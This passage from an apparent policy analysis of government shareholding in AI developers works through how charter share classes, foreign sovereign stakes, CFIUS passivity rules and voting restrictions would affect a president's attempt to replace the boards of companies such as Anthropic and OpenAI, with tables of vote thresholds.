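The bill doesn't specify how two holders would share rights that the charter gives to one. If the two holders split the rights equally, the Commission would have half of Class F's 50.1 percent and half of Class A's 49.9 percent, or exactly 50 percent of the general vote. The founders would surely vote their own Class F share, but many small investors would not vote. If the holders of three-quarters of the other Class A shares voted, the Commission would cast 53 percent of the votes and could elect every director whom the trust does not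 choose.

The Commission and the trust would each have one Class T share, the class that elects a majority of the board. If they disagreed, neither could elect anyone. Directors of a Delaware company normally stay in office until shareholders elect their successors, so the sitting directors would remain, and a court could appoint a custodian to break the deadlock. The 60 percent penalty would give the Commission three-fifths of Class T, enough to choose most of Anthropic's directors alone.

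OpenAI would have the same problem to the extent that the foundation's right to appoint directors belongs to a class of shares. A president who controlled the Commission could then at least stop the foundation from replacing directors he liked.

### Foreign governments as shareholders

Foreign governments already invest in American AI developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor, has put money into OpenAI and xAI, and the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. The voting rights attached to these holdings are mostly not public. In 2024 another Abu Dhabi state investor bought a large part of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX's stake in Anthropic, and those shares reportedly carried no votes. Norway's fund owns ordinary voting shares in Alphabet and Meta, but the founders of both companies hold special shares that give them most of the votes.

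Governments have also invested in AI companies at home. Chinese state funds have done so for more than a decade, often with rights over certain decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign investments for security risks. Under its rules, a foreign investor with 10 percent or less of a company's votes is exempt from review for control if it invests solely as a passive investor. This means it does not plan or intend to control the company, has no purpose other than passive investment, and does nothing inconsistent with that purpose.

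A stricter test applies to companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data, which could include many AI developers. The committee can review even a small stake if the investor gets private technical information, a seat on the board or the right to observe its meetings, or a role in important decisions about the technology. The rules exempt influence that comes only from voting shares, so an investor can vote against directors and still count as passive under this part of the test. A campaign to take over the board, however, would conflict with the general definition of passive.

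None of this applies to the US government's own stakes. A foreign fund with a stake like the Commerce Department's in Intel might count as passive, but could lose that status if its head of government publicly told the chief executive to resign, as Trump did. If a foreign investor breaks its commitments, the committee can impose penalties and the president can order it to sell, but nobody has a similar power over the president.

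### A president tries to replace a board

The differences between the restrictions are clearest at a developer without special shares. In this example, every share has one vote, all the board seats are up for election, and the president supports a rival slate. Holders of 75 percent of the non-government shares vote. The table gives the percentage of their votes that the president's slate must exceed to win, calculated with the formulas in each restriction's section.

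| Rule for the state's votes | State owns 5% | State owns 10% | State owns 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 46.5% | 42.6% | none |
| Statutory ban on voting | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Echo voting on every matter | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cap at 10% of all votes | 46.5% | 42.6% | 36.7% |
| Agreement to vote with the board | 53.5% | 57.4% | impossible |
| Reserved-matter list that includes electing directors | 46.5% | 42.6% | none |

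Suppose that 45 percent of the other holders' votes go to the president's slate. Without a restriction, the slate loses if the government owns 5 percent of the company and wins if it owns 10 percent. The 10 percent cap changes neither result, because neither stake exceeds it. If the government owns half the company, the cap means the president needs some of the other holders' votes, but 45 percent of them is more than enough.

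The reserved-matter list has no effect on this contest at all, even though the company could truthfully describe the stake as mostly passive.

A voting ban and echo voting both leave the decision to the other shareholders. Under a ban, however, a government with half the shares might prevent a quorum by not attending. The president could not install his own directors this way, but he could keep a board he liked in office by telling officials to stay away. An echo rule that requires attendance removes this option.

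An agreement to vote with the board is the strictest of the six restrictions against this attempt. If the government held a 10 percent stake, the president's slate would lose even with 57 percent of the other shareholders' votes. But if the president persuaded the sitting directors to nominate his candidates, the other shareholders would need more than 57.4 percent of their votes to stop him. If the government held 50 percent, they could not stop him.

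A large private shareholder changes the figures considerably. Suppose the developer's founder owns 20 percent and always votes for the sitting board. The next table shows how much support the president's slate needs from the remaining shareholders if they vote 75 percent of their shares.

| Rule for the state's votes | State owns 5% | State owns 10% | State owns 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, or a list that includes electing directors | 63.3% | 59.5% | none |
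| Ban or echo voting | 67.8% | 69.0% | 94.4% |
| Cap at 10% of all votes | 63.3% | 59.5% | 72.2% |
| Agreement to vote with the board | 72.2% | 78.6% | impossible |

When the state's stake is small, the president needs a clear majority of the other shareholders under every rule. A voting ban or an echo rule gives the founder more weight as the state's stake grows, so when the state holds 50 percent, the founder can keep almost any board in office.

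That helps only if the founder resists the president. If the founder sides with the president, the same ban or echo rule helps the president. With the government holding half the shares and casting no independent votes, the slate they both back would need just 5.6 percent of the remaining votes. A founder who depended on federal contracts or export licenses might well agree to this, and the government would not have broken any voting restriction.

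A president who did not want to wait for the annual meeting would face a higher threshold, because removing directors mid-term in a Delaware company takes a majority of all the voting shares. If no founder holds a large stake, a government with 10 percent would need about the same support as for a merger, from 59 percent of the other holders' votes if it can vote freely to 74 percent under a ban. With exactly half the shares and no restriction, it would need the support of only one more share.
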